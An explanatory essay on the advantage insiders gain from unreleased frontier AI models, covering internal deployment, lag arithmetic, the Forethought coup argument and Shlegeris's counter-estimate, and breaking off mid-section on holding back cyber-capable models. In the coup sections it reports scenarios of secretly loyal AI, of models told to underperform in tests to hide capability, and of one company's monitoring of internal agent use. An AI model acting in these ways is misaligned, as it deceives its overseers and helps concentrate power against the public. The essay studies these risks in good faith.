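# Insider Advantage from Unreleased Frontier AI Models

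## What insiders have that outsiders do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they generally use a new model internally before they sell access to it. An insider is anyone who has access through a developer to its unreleased models or to knowledge of them, including ordinary technical staff as well as executives. Before release, insiders can use a system that outsiders cannot, often with fewer restrictions, and they know things about it that nobody else knows. Insider advantage is any benefit they can get from this. The internal–external gap is the difference between what a developer's staff can use and what outsiders can use at the same time. Writers on AI disagree about whether that gap is a temporary convenience or a source of real power, partly because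 they treat several different advantages as one.

### One model, from training run to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra is a convenient example because OpenAI published a good deal about what it did with the model before the launch.

Astra's development began with pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of data. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, at a site in Texas, according to Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A half-trained model has little use, but the staff training it can test it as it develops, and they may learn early that it will be strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, another frontier model, reports that early signs during training pointed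 to very strong general capabilities.

Post-training then turns the raw predictor into an assistant. For Astra, this included training to refuse dangerous requests and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's system rewards good attempts. Post-training produces several versions of a model. Anthropic took successive snapshots of Mythos Preview and also kept a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse. At this stage, the model's users are mostly the people training and testing it, and increasingly other models. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise.

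Staff inside the company use the model next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making Astra models more broadly available to staff as coding agents. Anthropic similarly held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before opening an early version to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026.

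The number of staff with access to an unreleased model can vary widely. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access: the whole company (perhaps including contractors), selected teams, and a few leaders or even the chief executive alone. They could not tell from public information whether companies widened internal access in stages, as companies do with customers. OpenAI's account of Astra shows that at least one company now widens internal access this way. Leadership also sees material that most others do not. The safeguards section of Astra's system card summarises an internal report, and OpenAI withheld some of the report's details because attackers might use them.

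Some outsiders get access to a model before its launch. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, both examined Astra, but their access was limited. UK AISI said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its work on Astra acting as an agent. METR, an independent testing organisation, had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the working they write out before answering. METR designed the exercise to run on its own schedule rather than around product launches, though each company could still withdraw silently partway through.

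The next step is staged access, which means giving a model to selected outside users before, or instead of, general release. On September 3 OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, one of its access programmes. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow "in the coming days", but without the most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigned those first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders admitted through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

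When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it decided against general release and gave the model only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may also keep a model in-house for its entire life.

A general release also puts insiders and outsiders level only briefly. On August 28, six days before Astra's launch, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of the model.

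### What counts as internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words and add that an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and producing value, whereas a system in development is not yet operational. The distinction is blurry in practice. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while the company was still developing it.

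In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately define an internally deployed model more broadly, as any model that does "privileged tasks" within the developer, even if outsiders can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or core infrastructure, such as writing training data, running evaluations and maintaining the systems on which models run.

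The two definitions differ on Astra's status the day after general release. If OpenAI's engineers keep using the ordinary customer version to build its successor, internal deployment has ended under the narrow definition but continues under the broad one. The narrow definition is better suited to questions about exclusive access, since it covers exactly what other people cannot have. It can also apply to released models. Stix and colleagues count prompts and connected databases as parts of an AI "system", so a released model that runs inside the company with different instructions and tools is arguably still a system that only the company has. The broad definition is still a useful reminder that employees and customers remain in different positions after launch.

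### Four advantages, which come apart

Earlier access is the most obvious advantage and the only one that releasing the model completely removes. It lasts until outsiders can use an equally good model, whoever makes it.

Insiders may also work without some of the safeguards that a developer places on a model (refusal training, filters, monitoring and usage limits), both before and after release. Kwon and Casper contrast customers, whose access is metered, logged and limited to a fixed interface, with employees, who in some companies can rewrite the standing instructions that govern how the model behaves. Published test scores can mislead readers about which version was tested. OpenAI noted that some of the cyber results it reported for Astra reflected what a Daybreak Blue user would get, not the default version it sells.

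Insiders' greater computing power per person is easier to overlook, because they may be using the same model as customers. Developers give employees access to very large clusters, as Stix and colleagues observe, while customers pay for each unit of use. A model accomplishes more when it can think for longer, run many copies of itself or try again. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten long hacking exercises at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A user limited to one attempt at each exercise would therefore expect to solve about six, rather than the nine possible with repeated attempts. In another test, OpenAI let Astra run with up to 64 subordinate agents, and it worked for 29 hours before it first broke into a web browser. It is much harder to establish how much computing power a typical employee can use. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share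 of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models.

The last advantage is knowledge of what is coming, which requires no access to the model. Someone who has never used Astra might know that the run was going well, that OpenAI had paused part of it, or roughly when the launch would be. Charnock and colleagues treat news of a new pretraining run, well before release, as sensitive business information that a competitor would value. Insiders can have this knowledge before there is a model to use. It stops being exclusive when the company makes an announcement, which may come well before a release or not at all.

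Few people have all four advantages. A partner using Mythos Preview has early access, but only for the purpose Anthropic permits. An engineer midway through a pretraining run may have a lot of foreknowledge but no usable model. Once a model is generally released, foreknowledge about it is no longer an advantage, but extra computing power remains as useful as before.

### The company and the employee

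Each of these advantages also depends on who is being compared with whom.

A company's rivals have unreleased models of their own, so its advantage over them should be measured by comparing its best internal model with theirs, and the products on sale hardly matter. Two developers could each be half a year ahead of the public but level with each other, and then neither's private model would give it an advantage over the other. In METR's exercise, four companies shared their most capable internal models in the same month, which shows that several private frontiers exist at the same time.

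An individual insider has an advantage over everyone who lacks such access. Parity between companies doesn't shrink that advantage, but it does increase the number of people who have it. In the example just given, staff at both developers are half a year ahead of a journalist, a trader or a civil servant.

A company's lead does not pass automatically to its employees. The company decides what its clusters run and which teams see which model. OpenAI monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, with an alert system that paged people who could stop a task. An employee pursuing a private project would be using only part of the company's capability, under observation, for a purpose the company had not approved. Stix and colleagues also distinguish the company from the employee. They examine the power that a company might accumulate through internal models and exclude the "rogue employee"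 who abuses access for personal ends.

### Lag and capability distance

When people say insiders are "six months ahead," they are describing a lag, the time between insiders getting a model and outsiders getting one of equal capability. Capability distance is how much better the internal model is than the best model outsiders can use today. Both measures include models from every developer, so the lag ends when any developer releases an equally good model, even if the internal model is never released.

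Time and ability are connected only through the speed of progress. One common yardstick for ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Suppose that the time horizon of the best models grows steadily and doubles every D months. A lag of L months then corresponds to a capability distance of

2^(L/D)

where the result is the insiders' time horizon divided by the outsiders'. With a doubling every four months, a four-month lag means a factor of 2 and a seven-month lag a factor of about 3.4. If outsiders can hand over tasks of ten hours, insiders can hand over tasks of twenty hours in the one case and about 34 in the other. Now halve the doubling time to two months. The same four-month lag means a factor of 4, or forty-hour tasks, although nobody has held anything back for a day longer. All of these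 figures, and those in the table, are arithmetic and not measurements.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The table also shows that a factor of 2 corresponds to an eight-month lead when progress is slow and a two-month lead when it is fast. If progress speeds up enough, a company could therefore shorten the delay before releasing its models each year and still leave outsiders further behind in capability.

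The formula simplifies the distance in two ways. Models arrive in steps, so the distance jumps when a company's staff get a new one and falls back when outsiders catch up. The distance also depends heavily on what is measured. Before Astra's launch, the best OpenAI model to compare it with was its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an OpenAI test of working out how compiled programs function, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems and Sol 68.7%, a ratio of 1.4. On Irregular's set of 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, a ratio of 2.5. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any reasoning. It put the time horizons at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, a ratio of 8.6, but warned that Astra may have met some of the problems in training. The lowest ratio is not very informative, because a model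 that solves 99.2% of a test has almost no room left to show a lead, but even the other two differ by a factor of more than three. All three ratios compare OpenAI only with itself, so they would overstate the distance if a rival was already selling something better than Sol.

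## The case that exclusive access could be decisive

Some writers think that a private lead in AI could eventually let a few people take control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Stix and colleagues published a related argument the same month. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They start from what companies do with models in-house and worry that power could build up inside these companies before anyone outside noticed.

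Both arguments are mainly about future systems. Forethought says its scenarios need AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. But some of the premises are closer to being true than others.

| Premise | Present or future? |
|---|---|
| Insiders use better models than the public can | Already true, at least for periods |
| AI surpasses top experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power | Future |
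| AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whom a ruler needs | Future |
| One or two developers get far ahead of all the others | Future; several developers now have private frontier models |
| Only a few people in a company can use its best model freely | Mostly future; Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely |
| Outsiders cannot tell how capable the internal models are | Partly true now; companies reveal some of it, often by choice |

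### Power without other people

The argument starts from the fact that ambitious leaders have long needed other people's help. Generals need soldiers, presidents need officials, and both need people to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist, which limits what a leader can do. AI that could do their jobs would remove that limit, because the leader could replace anyone who objected.

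Forethought envisions an AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, while using no more computation than a human brain. It can also control robots to do physical work. The number of copies matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI company could run enough copies, working around the clock, to match between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The range is so wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand. The world's research and development employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers, so even the lowest figure would give one company a research staff a quarter of that size, and its leaders could assign all of it to one project.

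Such AI could make coups easier in several ways. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone, or a developer could build systems that secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. Forethought also warns that a few people could have exclusive access to these capabilities. This risk bears most directly on insiders because it can arise inside a company before any army or government has adopted the technology.

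The argument depends on the access being exclusive. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, raised the objection that other people could use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson agreed with him that exclusive access removes this defence, because the others would not have AI as good. Forethought also accepts that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country.

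### How access could narrow to a few people

Forethought expects fewer organisations to build frontier models, and fewer people inside each one to control them.

Rising training costs will force some developers out, and a government might merge the remaining ones in the name of security. AI taking over AI research would have the largest effect. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Roughly three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from ChatGPT. In that case, a developer four months ahead of its rivals would have a huge lead, and could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs.

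Forethought also lists trends that work against concentration. Many more groups were training near-frontier models than before 2020, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold each year, so smaller developers could often match a frontier model one or two years later. Forethought considers the pressures towards concentration stronger, but much of that judgement rests on an expected speed-up in research, which would make being a year behind a greater disadvantage.

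Inside a company, access is fairly wide today because researchers need the best models to do their work. Many people therefore know what a model can do, and some of them might object if the leadership misused it. Forethought expects this check to weaken. As models become more dangerous, a company will have good reasons to restrict what its staff can use, but its chief executive could demand an exemption, and so could a head of state, citing national security. Once AI does the research, the company will no longer need the researchers who had access. Its leaders could also reserve more computing power for their own projects and hide how good their best model was, for example by instructing it to underperform in tests.

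A monitoring system like the one OpenAI used for internal work with Astra might well catch an engineer with a private project, but it is a much weaker check on an executive who can order staff to switch it off.

### From access to a coup

In Forethought's account, a small group with enough automated researchers could develop autonomous weapons without employing engineers who might report the project. It could also hack into autonomous weapons that the army already had, or use AI to plan its political strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The hacking route requires the army to have adopted AI first, so the advantage from exclusive access depends partly on military adoption.

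Davidson told AXRP that a coup does not require a force that could defeat the whole army, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so they tend to support whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize radio stations and important buildings to make it look as if they have already won. If nobody visibly resists, even soldiers who preferred the old government have reason to go along. Davidson thought that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest were unsure what the others would do.

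When Filan asked on AXRP whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone, Davidson said that it was "a lot less clear". The obvious use of a private superhuman adviser would be to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. Without that step, the plotters would need something like automated factories that could quickly produce advanced drones or nanobots. Davidson called the claims about superintelligence behind this scenario "sci-fi-esque". On his account, exclusive access is dangerous mostly because it helps someone control the AI systems on which a state depends.

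A company has exclusive access to its models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in their development to get it. But a head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. A company would have to hide its systems' loyalty from its own staff, its customers and the army, and someone might discover it years later by testing a stored copy with better methods. Davidson also told AXRP that armies would use hundreds of specialised systems, and that controlling them all through one secretly loyal model might be impossible.

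A second developer of similar strength would make a plot harder still. The two companies' models could check each other for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's model control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Forethought maintains that a serious risk remains when several companies are similarly capable, but the danger is greatest when one company is far ahead.

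Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he described to AXRP as "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of uncertain steps, each with a probability of perhaps 40%, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. The estimate also covers coups that rely on openly or secretly loyal AI, so we can't infer from it how likely he thinks a coup through exclusive access alone would be.

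### Why a company might release less

A company that sells access to its models has a financial incentive to release them. Stix and colleagues argue that this incentive could weaken as the models become more useful inside the company.

AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might suddenly have the equivalent of tens of millions, and it could gain far more by using the model in-house than by selling access to it. Scarce computing power would sharpen this trade-off, because chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave 2029 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate his job.

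Competition could push in the same direction. When a company releases a model, its rivals can use it in their own research and learn how far ahead the company is. A company that believes the first to build human-level AI will win most of the market may therefore prefer not to release its model. Stix and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its only product would be a superintelligent system. They infer that the company will probably never release the models it builds along the way.

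They acknowledged having little evidence that companies in general were moving in this direction. OpenAI's decision to sell Astra shows that the commercial reason for release was still strong in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but its limits on the model suggest a concern about misuse, so the case is weak evidence of a commercial motive for withholding it. However, outsiders may find it hard to tell the two motives apart, and a company could have both.

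### A lead that grows out of sight

Keeping a model in-house matters more if it helps to build the next one. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer can get from a given amount of computing power. They assume that it normally triples each year, so that after t years it is 3^t times its starting level. They then imagine a company whose internal AI raises the yearly factor from three to nine. This company makes a normal year's progress in the time t for which

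9^t = 3

which gives t = 0.5, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but raising the yearly factor from three to nine only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly factor of 27, and the company would then need only four months.

Even the slower version produces a growing lead. If a rival starts level and continues at the normal pace, the company will be one normal year ahead in efficiency after one year and two years ahead after two years. The growth becomes explosive only if each new model speeds up research further, so that the yearly factor keeps rising. Stix and colleagues think this feedback loop is plausible, but they assumed the factor of nine and did not measure what internal AI can do. If the rival had a comparable research model, it would speed up too and the gap might not grow, though the public would still fall behind both companies.

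Outsiders might not notice if a company improved its algorithms on the hardware it already had and kept the resulting models private. They can usually follow progress by testing the models that companies release, and large purchases of chips or new data centres suggest that more is coming, but this company would give neither signal. Stix and colleagues warn that such a company could gain very advanced capabilities without any event alerting the outside world. Their argument would be weaker if outside testers regularly saw internal models. METR did see some in early 2026, but that exercise was voluntary.

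They also doubt that the usual limits on corporate power would keep up. Regulators investigate and write rules at human speed, and employees gain little by striking if AI does most of the work. A company with a vast AI workforce might outcompete human firms in almost any industry it entered. It might also acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without elections or a constitution to restrain it.

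This power could build up gradually, without a plot. Stix and colleagues describe how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for advice and strategic operations, until the company had political influence that nobody voted to give it. They also imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model, who might start with harmless uses and gradually turn to personal aims. In an ordinary corporate abuse of power, other people have to carry out the instructions, and they leave records. A capable AI system could do much of that work in their place.

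### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave people who share these worries a real case to consider. The model could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, which made the hacking route look less speculative to some of them. A small group with such a tool would need fewer accomplices and less expertise to disrupt important networks. The group might not have to overpower a government if it could cause enough confusion during, for example, a disputed election.

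The decision about access also worried them. By choosing its partners, Anthropic also chose which software to protect first and whom to trust with a potentially dangerous tool. Giving defenders a head start is close to what Forethought recommends for cyber capabilities, and each flaw the defenders repair makes a later attack harder. But a private company made the choice using its own criteria, without an agreed public framework. A country that needs a foreign company's permission to use the best available defences has lost some control over its own security, however responsibly the company behaves.

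Mythos Preview provides evidence about cyber offence but little about whether AI can replace an army or devise a successful political strategy, so it supports only part of the original argument. The worry about small groups would also outlast exclusive access. If competitors soon build similar models and open-weight versions follow, many small groups will be able to cause more disruption, but Anthropic's insiders will have lost their special position. Exclusive access matters until then, and what an attacker could do in that time depends on how quickly defenders repair the flaws.

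### If AI cannot replace human cooperation

The premise that is hardest to satisfy is that AI could replace nearly all the people whose help a ruler now needs. If that is false, or becomes true only in the distant future, plotters would still have to persuade soldiers and officials to join them. Exclusive access would give the plotters better advice and tools, but most of what is new about the coup scenario would be gone.

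Insiders could still have an unfair advantage if their model does something valuable better than the models available to others, for long enough that they can use it. It does not have to surpass every human expert. A company with a better private model might develop a product sooner or find flaws in a competitor's software, even if several developers had similarly capable models and all of them still employed thousands of people.

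Gaining undue political influence does not require replacing human cooperation either. Davidson told AXRP that Elon Musk was already altering the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to promote political views he liked. Stix and colleagues cite a report that Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. These examples support the claim that people who control an AI system may be tempted to use it politically, but they do not show that an unreleased model gives its owner more influence, because Grok was public and its reach came from its users.

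A private model might help its owner more quietly, with better advice on lobbying, negotiation or public opinion than anyone on the other side could get. Forethought is unsure how far AI will surpass humans at such work, but even a modest improvement could matter in a close contest. The owner would still have to win over voters, legislators or business partners, who could refuse. The weaker conclusions are therefore easier to defend than the prediction of a coup, but a real advantage could still be too small or too brief to change much.

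## The case that the advantage is small and short-lived

People who doubt that insiders have much of an advantage usually argue that competition forces companies to release new models soon after finishing them, and that employees know less than outsiders suppose. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the fullest case for this view in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post he wrote with a co-author. The post includes a numerical estimate of the advantage, which is Shlegeris's own.

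### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

Shlegeris estimates how much a frontier company's private information is worth to him by imagining a choice. He could have either a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know at some future date, or a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information its employees normally see. He would presumably choose the job if the crystal ball looked one day ahead, and the crystal ball if it looked five years ahead. He guesses that he would value the two equally if it looked 2.5 months ahead.

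Some company secrets come out long after 2.5 months and others never do, so the figure isn't the lag before they become public. The crystal ball would also show him news from every other company and from independent researchers, which he wouldn't get from the job.

The figure also depends on who is choosing. Shlegeris talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time. They mostly tell him things their employers would be happy for him to know, though occasionally one mentions what seems to be an important secret. A journalist or civil servant without these contacts starts out knowing less, so the job would probably be worth more than 2.5 months to them.

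Shlegeris asked some AI company staff for their estimates, and the median was similar to his. This is a useful check because employees know secrets that he doesn't. However, he does not report how many people he asked or how he chose them, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. He also says he is not very sure of the answer, so the figure is a well-informed guess with some informal support from insiders.

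### What the job would teach him

Shlegeris arrives at his estimate by considering safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms in turn.

Shlegeris thinks employees' biggest advantage is knowing how companies make their models safe. They know which problems come up in training, how their company fixes them and how it prevents misuse. For example, he says the public knows very little about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published material on it. Employees can also judge which of their colleagues would make good decisions under pressure. Some of the employees he knows had moderately changed their views on the risks of AI because of what they learned inside, while others said the private information made little difference.

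This knowledge matters a lot to a safety researcher, but most of it would do little to help someone gain money or political influence. Much of the value of the 2.5 months therefore has little to do with the kinds of power that worry Forethought.

Insiders' early knowledge of capabilities may also give them little advantage. OpenAI once kept GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model, from the public for many months, but Shlegeris thinks companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them. Companies also sometimes publish information about models they don't release. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview within weeks of giving it to staff. In August 2026 it disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was better than its top public model, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders could not use either model freely,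 but they knew both existed and had some idea of how good they were.

Insiders can have a model early and still not understand its importance. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. Staff at American companies were also surprised by how good the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was.

Shlegeris considers algorithms the least important area. He lists only three secrets that would have helped him much, all now largely public. The first is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI staff knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them. Second, OpenAI staff probably learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Third, OpenAI knew early how much models improve when they learn to reason step by step, and kept fairly quiet about it.

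He adds that companies cannot have many valuable secrets about algorithms if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. But he concedes that developers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation lets them copy some of a frontier model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them, so the gap in knowledge could be larger than the gap in performance.

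### How well companies keep secrets

Companies restrict some information to particular teams. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's access closes somewhat more than half of the gap between what a researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows. The employee also has no official access to what rival companies are doing, and may hear about an important discovery elsewhere no sooner than Shlegeris does.

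Rumours partly make up for this. Some companies are good at keeping track of their competitors, and Shlegeris often hears about one company from friends at another. Rumours make each company's secrets less exclusive, but mostly help people who are already well connected. One commenter had the impression that far more information passes between companies than from companies to the public, and that companies had kept many trade secrets from outside researchers. If so, rumours narrow the gap between companies more than the gap between companies and the public.

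The same commenter pointed out that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but knowing which ones the company takes seriously is a better guide to the future than public discussion.

Shlegeris's examples may also make secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. He can only list secrets he eventually heard about, which leaves out any that a company has kept successfully. The employees he consulted could partly correct for this, but only for secrets they knew about at their own companies.

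OpenAI's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that rumours leave rivals with an incomplete picture. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict held-out code. He wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because it would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The disclosure would have mattered little if they already knew.

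### What the estimate leaves out

Shlegeris explicitly excludes the benefit of using the newest models for research. His figure covers only what insiders know, so an employee could learn almost nothing and still get far more work done with a better model. He also doesn't count the benefit of doing experiments. Another commenter argued that researchers learn more by running their own experiments than by reading about other people's, and that even a perfect copy of a company's documents would not give an outsider that benefit.

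Being an insider also has drawbacks. People who believe their company has found the secret to some capability may ignore better work elsewhere, just as established companies have often dismissed start-ups that later overtook them.

The estimate's purpose also limits how widely it applies. Shlegeris asks which information would help him make AI go well, and he says that the information employees have and he lacks is mainly commercially relevant or otherwise sensitive. A product's launch date would hardly affect his research but could be worth a great deal to an investor, so a trader facing the same choice might value the job very differently.

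### Why companies release early

OpenAI had a large lead when it launched ChatGPT. Shlegeris thinks that it could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months without losing business, because its customers could buy a similar model from someone else.

Delaying a model's release would be expensive for Anthropic. The company published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the previous quarter. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had led the market for long. Since late 2025 Anthropic had also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, and it would owe this money even if business was poor.

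The 80% figure does not mean that Anthropic would lose most of its revenue by delaying a model for six months. Customers tend to move to a new model when one appears, and many might keep paying for the old one if nothing better were available. But a competitor would probably offer something better.

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions problems with one model's data retention and a possible seasonal drop in demand, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from weaker models.

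These pressures give companies a strong reason to release good models, but not necessarily their best ones. A company only has to offer a model that competes with the others on sale. If two companies both had much better models in-house, each could keep its customers with a weaker one as long as the other did the same. This arrangement would be unstable because either company could win customers by releasing its better model first, and the argument from competition relies on that temptation. The argument is weaker if a company expects to gain more by using its best model for research, as Stix and colleagues fear, or has enough money to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

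Release also helps rivals catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a recurring cycle in which one company launches an impressive model and others work out its key advances and copy them. But the cycle begins with the launch, so rivals would have less to study if the company kept the model to itself.

### "Not that far ahead"

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told *Fortune* that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. She presented this as good for society. In the longer extract that Willison (2024) reproduces, she says that people can get an intuitive sense of what AI can do and prepare for more advanced systems, and contrasts this with how earlier technologies reached the public.

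The Decoder instead inferred that no big improvement was coming soon, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, took Murati's words as confirmation that progress had plateaued. OpenAI released o1 three months later. According to Shlegeris, it was much better than earlier models in some areas, and the project behind it had existed since at least November 2023. Murati may not have counted unfinished research, or she may have thought the early results were not far ahead. In either case, OpenAI was already working on an important advance when she reassured the public that the gap was small.

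Her statement describes one company in 2024, so it is poor evidence about the present. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that it still applies, since more than two dozen people told Mills that the two companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

### When the advantage would grow

Shlegeris expects competition to shrink employees' advantage in the near term, but thinks it could later become much larger if one company pulled ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. Once confident that no rival was close, that company would feel less pressure to release its models, and the ones it used for research could become much better than the ones it sold. Rumours might also stop. He and Stix and colleagues have similar fears, and disagree more about timing.

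He expects outsiders to learn less even from released products, because companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access would. New laws could make companies more open. California's SB-53 already requires them to send a state office quarterly reports on the risks from models they use internally.

By late 2026 AI was contributing to its own development, but no company had clearly left its rivals behind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's progress in pretraining had accelerated steeply that year. He attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thought a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.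 Anthropic is aiming for the same kind of acceleration. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to build better AI. If several companies succeed at about the same time, they may stay level and still feel pressure to release their models.

The gap could also widen in a way Shlegeris does not discuss. Mills's sources said OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough for the public, and people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If both companies withheld models for this reason, their staff would move further ahead of the public without either company pulling ahead of the other.

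### How much a short lead is worth

People who worry about insider advantage can argue that even a two-month lead would matter if progress were fast enough. Shlegeris agrees, warning that being two months behind then could make much of an outsider's research irrelevant, and that the public might get a say only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

In Forethought's scenario, AI research speeds up ninefold and makes three years' progress in four months. If that pace were steady, a 2.5-month lead would be worth almost two years of progress at today's rate, and outsiders would be using models that insiders considered badly out of date. This result depends on the speedup having already happened, so it doesn't show that a short lead is decisive now.

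The same lead gives insiders a much smaller advantage if progress is slower. Suppose insiders get models 2.5 months early and the time horizon doubles every four months. Their models could then handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the public's could. That would be useful, but an outsider could often make up the difference with more human help, and most organisations take longer than 2.5 months to make good use of a new model.

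Still, if employees get each new model at about the time the public gets the previous one, they can stay 2.5 months ahead for as long as they keep their jobs. That lead helps most with opportunities they can use quickly. An attacker may need only a few days with a better hacking tool, and an investor who knows about a launch in advance may need only one trade. Building a business or a political movement takes much longer, and the public would have the same model before the work was far along.

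## The case for holding the strongest models back

Because attackers could act so quickly, some developers withhold models with strong hacking skills from general release, while their own staff keep using them. Defenders of this policy can accept that it gives insiders an advantage and argue that protecting everyone else justifies it.

### Letting defenders go first

A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders are slower. Someone has to confirm each flaw, then write and test a patch, and users have to install it. Until they do, an attacker can exploit the flaw.

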